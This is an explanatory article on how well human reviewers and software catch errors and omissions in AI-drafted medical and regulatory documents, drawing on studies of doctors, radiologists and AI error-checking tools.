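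If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, clause 3.3 of the draft European rule requires the company to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records of the reviews and that people may have to check every output.

Drapeau would extend this idea to language models by qualifying each reviewer for a particular task, system and version. This would resemble the test that makers of sterile drugs run on their staff. Operators carry out the entire filling process with a nutrient broth in place of the drug, and if bacteria grow in the vials, both the operators and the process fail. Planting errors in documents could test reviewers in the same way, provided they had no more time than usual. The approach could be expensive, because the company would have to reassess its reviewers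 after each material change to the model, and vendors release new versions often.

Neither approach would have helped Purolea much. The company already had a legal duty to review its procedures, and its owner, who had not heard of process validation, would probably not have read an annex on AI. Someone who knew the manufacturing rules could have told the owner about validation before the first product was sold.

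## Do reviewers catch the errors?

The rules for journals, drug applications and factories rest on the assumption that a human reviewer will find a draft's mistakes. The Purolea case doesn't test that assumption, because nobody there reviewed the AI's documents. Researchers have tested it on doctors, who now use AI to draft hospital records and replies to patients. In one experiment, most doctors missed most of the errors. In another, doctors who corrected AI drafts produced better documents than colleagues who wrote their own.

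### Two experiments with doctors

In a simulation described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typing error in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

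In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed reply unedited, so at least a fifth edited each one but left the error in. Edits are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has checked the facts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

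All 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) report the Kyoto University trial of hospital documents, which did include doctors working without AI. Seventeen doctors in an eye department each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. Eight corrected AI drafts, and nine worked from the same templates without AI. Specialists who didn't know who had written what then scored each document from 0 to 10.

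| Average score | AI draft, unedited | Doctor without AI | AI draft corrected by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Corrected drafts scored higher than doctors' own text, but in the main analysis the difference was statistically significant only for the letters. Correcting a summary took about a minute less than writing one, and correcting a letter took about a minute more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only one specialist scored each case, and the department had helped to develop the tool. The scores measure the quality of the finished document, not the share of errors that the doctors found.

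The two results are compatible. The unedited Kyoto drafts scored worst of the three, so most of them probably had something obvious to fix, and the doctors had the patient's record to work from. In the American simulation, 14 of the 18 drafts had no serious error, and the researchers suspect that a run of good drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If they are right, a better model could make the remaining errors harder to catch, because reviewers would have less reason to expect them.

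Doctors correct AI drafts in everyday use. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often changed names, doses and details of tests, though a record of edits can't include errors that nobody noticed. Clinicians also make mistakes without AI. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

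### Automation bias, fluent text and time pressure

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

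Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped a lot, but not enough for a company to rely on seniority alone to protect its reviewers from automation bias.

The radiologists saw a suggested category, not a paragraph of text. According to the review, it is plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it found tested this directly. One reason to expect this effect is that a wrong word can fit a sentence as well as the right one. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a patient's narrowed heart valve was "moderate" in the record but "severe" in a summary. Nothing in the sentence signals the error, so a reader would have to check the record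 to find it.

If a study report contains 2,000 statements and a checker needs one minute to compare each with its source, the full check takes about 33 hours. If the deadline leaves only ten hours, the checker has 18 seconds per statement. That is enough time to judge whether a sentence sounds right, but seldom enough to open a table and find the relevant row.

The evidence is mixed on whether faster drafting will free up those hours, as companies may hope. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies, mostly of reports on scans and X-rays, and judged none to be at low risk of bias. In a 2024 study of the short conclusions that radiologists write, editing an AI draft took 18.3 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline, and readers changed about twice as many words.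 In a study of brain scans, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. We can't conclude much about a 300-page report from such short times, but the slower editing does show that a ready-made draft can add work.

Studies of patient messages also found that AI drafts can add work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts gave doctors more to edit. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the unused ones added to what they had to review. If a manager shortens the schedule before measuring how much time AI saves, the cut will probably come out of review time.

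### Why omissions are harder to see

When a draft leaves out a fact, the reviewer has no statement to look up, and fluent writing makes the account seem complete. Only five of the 20 primary care doctors caught the error in the reply about the child with ketoacidosis. The reply gave sensible advice about stomach viruses but didn't treat the symptoms as an emergency. A doctor writing from scratch would have had to start from the symptoms.

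Omissions also seem to be at least as common as invented statements. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. In the study of chart summaries, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments and reported missing information more often than hallucinations, though they could report only the gaps they noticed.

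Matsubara, in another article on AI medical writing, lists two related errors: leaving out a clinically critical subgroup and distorting how a risk comes across. For example, a draft might correctly report that 2% of all patients in a trial had a serious fall in blood pressure but omit the 15% rate among those with kidney disease. A reviewer who looks up the 2% will find it in the table and miss the omission.

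### From doctors to medical writers

In medical writing, a quality control checker compares each statement with the source tables. The primary care doctors in these experiments had to rely largely on their own knowledge to see that a reply was wrong. A trained checker should therefore find many more wrong numbers than those doctors found wrong replies.

McMinn and colleagues came closest to measuring whether professional writers catch errors in AI drafts when they compared revised AI drafts with lay summaries written from scratch. But the texts were only a page long, and the researchers didn't plant errors to count how many the writers found.

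The doctors' results apply more directly to the physician who reads a finished report before signing it. That physician usually reads for medical sense and relies on others to have checked the numbers, much as the primary care doctors read the replies. The report is also far longer than a message to a patient, and its errors are likely to be further apart. A company should assume that the physician will miss many errors, and shouldn't count this reading as a second check of the facts.

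### How many errors a check leaves

An invented example shows how much depends on the share of the text that people check. Suppose 1% of the 2,000 statements in an AI-drafted study report are wrong, so the draft contains 20 errors. This is a little better than the hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues found, which would give 29. The number of errors left after a check is:

errors left = 20 × (1 − share of statements checked × share of errors found in them)

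| Check | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| All statements, with 90% of errors found | 18 | 2 |
| A random tenth, with 90% of errors found | About 2 | About 18 |
| All statements, with one third of errors found | About 7 | About 13 |

The checker in the second row is as careful as the one in the first but never sees most of the errors. The checker in the third row reads everything but does no better than the average primary care doctor in the simulation. If a company reports only that "a qualified person reviewed the document", readers can't tell which of the three cases applies.

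A random sample is still useful for estimating how many errors a draft contains. If a checker finds two errors in 200 statements, the other 1,800 probably contain about 18 more, so the company should check them all rather than just correct the two and approve the report. A sample can also make a draft look better than it is, since there is about a 12% chance that a random tenth of the statements contains none of the 20 errors. Sampling works best for an error that the model repeats throughout, such as using the wrong denominator in every table.

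The calculation leaves out omissions altogether, because a missing fact is not one of the 2,000 statements.

### Links, second readers and planted errors

Software can link each sentence to the table or page that supports it, so the checker doesn't have to search for the source. If a lookup takes 20 seconds instead of a minute, the full check of 2,000 statements falls from 33 hours to 11. But the checker still has to open the link and read the source, because a link can lead to the wrong row, just as an invented reference can carry a working DOI. Links also don't reveal omissions. To find those, the software could list every row of the safety tables that no sentence cites, and a physician could decide which belong in the text.

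A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. If a report contains 20 errors and each reviewer independently finds 90% of them, an average of 0.2 errors remain after both checks, or one error in every five such reports. If both reviewers miss the same difficult errors, two still remain after the second check. Reviewers with the same training and checklist may well come close to this second case. A better pair would be a checker who works from the text to the tables and a physician who starts from the tables. They should work separately, because a reviewer who knows a colleague has approved a page may check it less carefully.

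A company could plant errors to measure how well its own reviewers catch them, but a fair test needs more than a handful. A reviewer who finds 18 of 20 planted errors scores 90%, but their true rate probably lies between about 68% and 99%. The errors also have to be realistic. When Paul Litvak planted mistakes in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, the first set was so easy to spot that the test was useless, and Litvak had to delete information as well as alter it. A company should also use both kinds of error, and plant them in a copy of an old report so that none can reach a regulator.

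Hullings and White propose scaling review to risk, with more checking for safety data and efficacy endpoints. This makes sense when there isn't time to check everything. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 statements concern these subjects and contain four of the 20 errors. If reviewers check all 400 and find 90% of the errors in them, about 16 errors remain in the report, but on average fewer than one concerns safety or efficacy. Somebody has to rank the sections before knowing where the errors are, though, and a wrong dose in the methods section can mislead a regulator as badly as a wrong result.

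### Software that checks drafts

AI models can check a draft for far less than a person costs. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper, and the weakest found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that all measures and exclusions had been reported, and no system flagged its absence.

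Another AI judged whether the systems' comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the results. Litvak also cites a study from Chenhao Tan's research group with a very similar best result, 71.6% across eight subject areas. The figure was much lower in *ProReviewer* (2026), where the best of several AI reviewers noticed 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. That reviewer ran on a small model and was asked to write a general review, not to hunt for errors. It sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

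How well AI models catch errors seems to depend heavily on their instructions. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models told to act as auditors found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document in cancer guidelines. They also flagged problems that human reviewers had missed, including mathematically invalid scoring formulas. When told to update a guideline instead, the models tended to repeat existing errors, such as an invalid trial number. The researchers suggest that experts should write the recommendations and AI should audit them, which reverses the usual division of work in drug companies.

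Other tools split a text into single claims and compare each with a source. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes one that labels each claim in a hospital summary as supported or unsupported by the patient's record. Two clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries clinically consistent. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic checker also corrected the claims it rejected. The initial answers contained 284 hallucinations. After correction, 32 answers (1.7%) still had a genuine error.

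Only about half of that checker's alarms were real. This could be acceptable for a study report, because a tool that found 18 of 20 errors and raised 18 false alarms would give a person 36 sentences to check. But the person might then read only those 36 and miss the other two errors. There could also be many more false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

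Software has done worst at checking for omissions. CONSORT is a checklist of what a published trial report should include, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), He, Bian and colleagues had 16 models assess 150 trial reports against 37 items. Pairs of trained methodologists had already assessed the same reports.

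The best model reached an F1 score of 0.887 for recognizing items that a report covered adequately. For items that were missing or inadequate, no model scored above 0.385. The models often classed an unreported item as "not applicable". They did this, for instance, when a report didn't mention any change to the trial's methods, although under CONSORT that omission counts as a failure. One leading model's overall accuracy of 80.6% obscures this problem because about 70% of the items were adequately reported, so a program that approved everything would have been right about 70% of the time.

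Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, obtained 85% accuracy with older models, but they used abstracts and asked about one item at a time, which is an easier task. In one of their two collections, answering "no" to every question would have been right 70% of the time. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but Litvak's 2026 results suggest that omissions remain the weak point. A company should list the required content itself and use software to check for each item by name, including the dose-formulation analysis that AutoIND left out.

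### Is approval enough?

Armitage (2025), in *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, argues that AI drafting raises no new problem of responsibility, because a clinician who reviews, edits and approves an AI-written document is accountable for it in the same way as for any other document. Sun, Miller and Hull had recommended telling patients about AI use, keeping the source material for a time, and settling who is liable for harm. Armitage considers these measures unnecessary because doctors already summarize visits without keeping a transcript, and a doctor who approves an AI summary can correct any errors in it.

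This argument is persuasive for a doctor who has just seen the patient and remembers what mattered, but less so for a study report, because nobody saw every patient in the trial and the writer knows most of them only as rows in a listing. The reviewer depends entirely on the source documents. The simulation with primary care doctors also casts doubt on Armitage's view that reviewers can easily catch and correct errors, although those doctors were not replying to patients they had just examined.

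Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) take the other side in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*. They use "oversight asymmetry" for a situation in which the person who must verify AI output lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly. Their test case is the discharge of newborns from hospital. Whether a baby is ready to go home depends on what nurses have seen, what the parents have learned and what several specialists think, and much of this never reaches the final document. Even a conscientious reviewer who has only the document can't verify it.

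The evidence for this account is thin. The researchers analysed 64 Reddit discussions, only seven of them about AI documentation, and did not observe any AI-drafted discharge documents. They present their conclusions as ideas for others to test. The concept is still useful because it draws attention to whether a named reviewer can do a specific job. The researchers say links to sources help only a reviewer who also has the expertise, time and authority to act on them. They don't object to giving one person heavy responsibility if that person has what the task requires, and some of the discussions described arrangements that worked.

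Much of the dispute disappears once we separate the two questions. Armitage is right that approval settles who is responsible for the text, and this gives a sponsor a reason to pay for careful review. But the reviewer seldom sets the deadline, and may be able to correct a paragraph but not to stop the company from using a tool that makes the same mistake in every report.

Suppose a medical officer receives a 300-page report on Thursday and the company wants it signed by Friday. Under Armitage's rule, the officer is fully accountable and ought to refuse. The company should decide before the report arrives whether the officer really can refuse, and who would then move the submission date. If the date can't move, a regulator will know from the signature whom to question about an error, but will have little reason to believe that anyone checked the report for errors.
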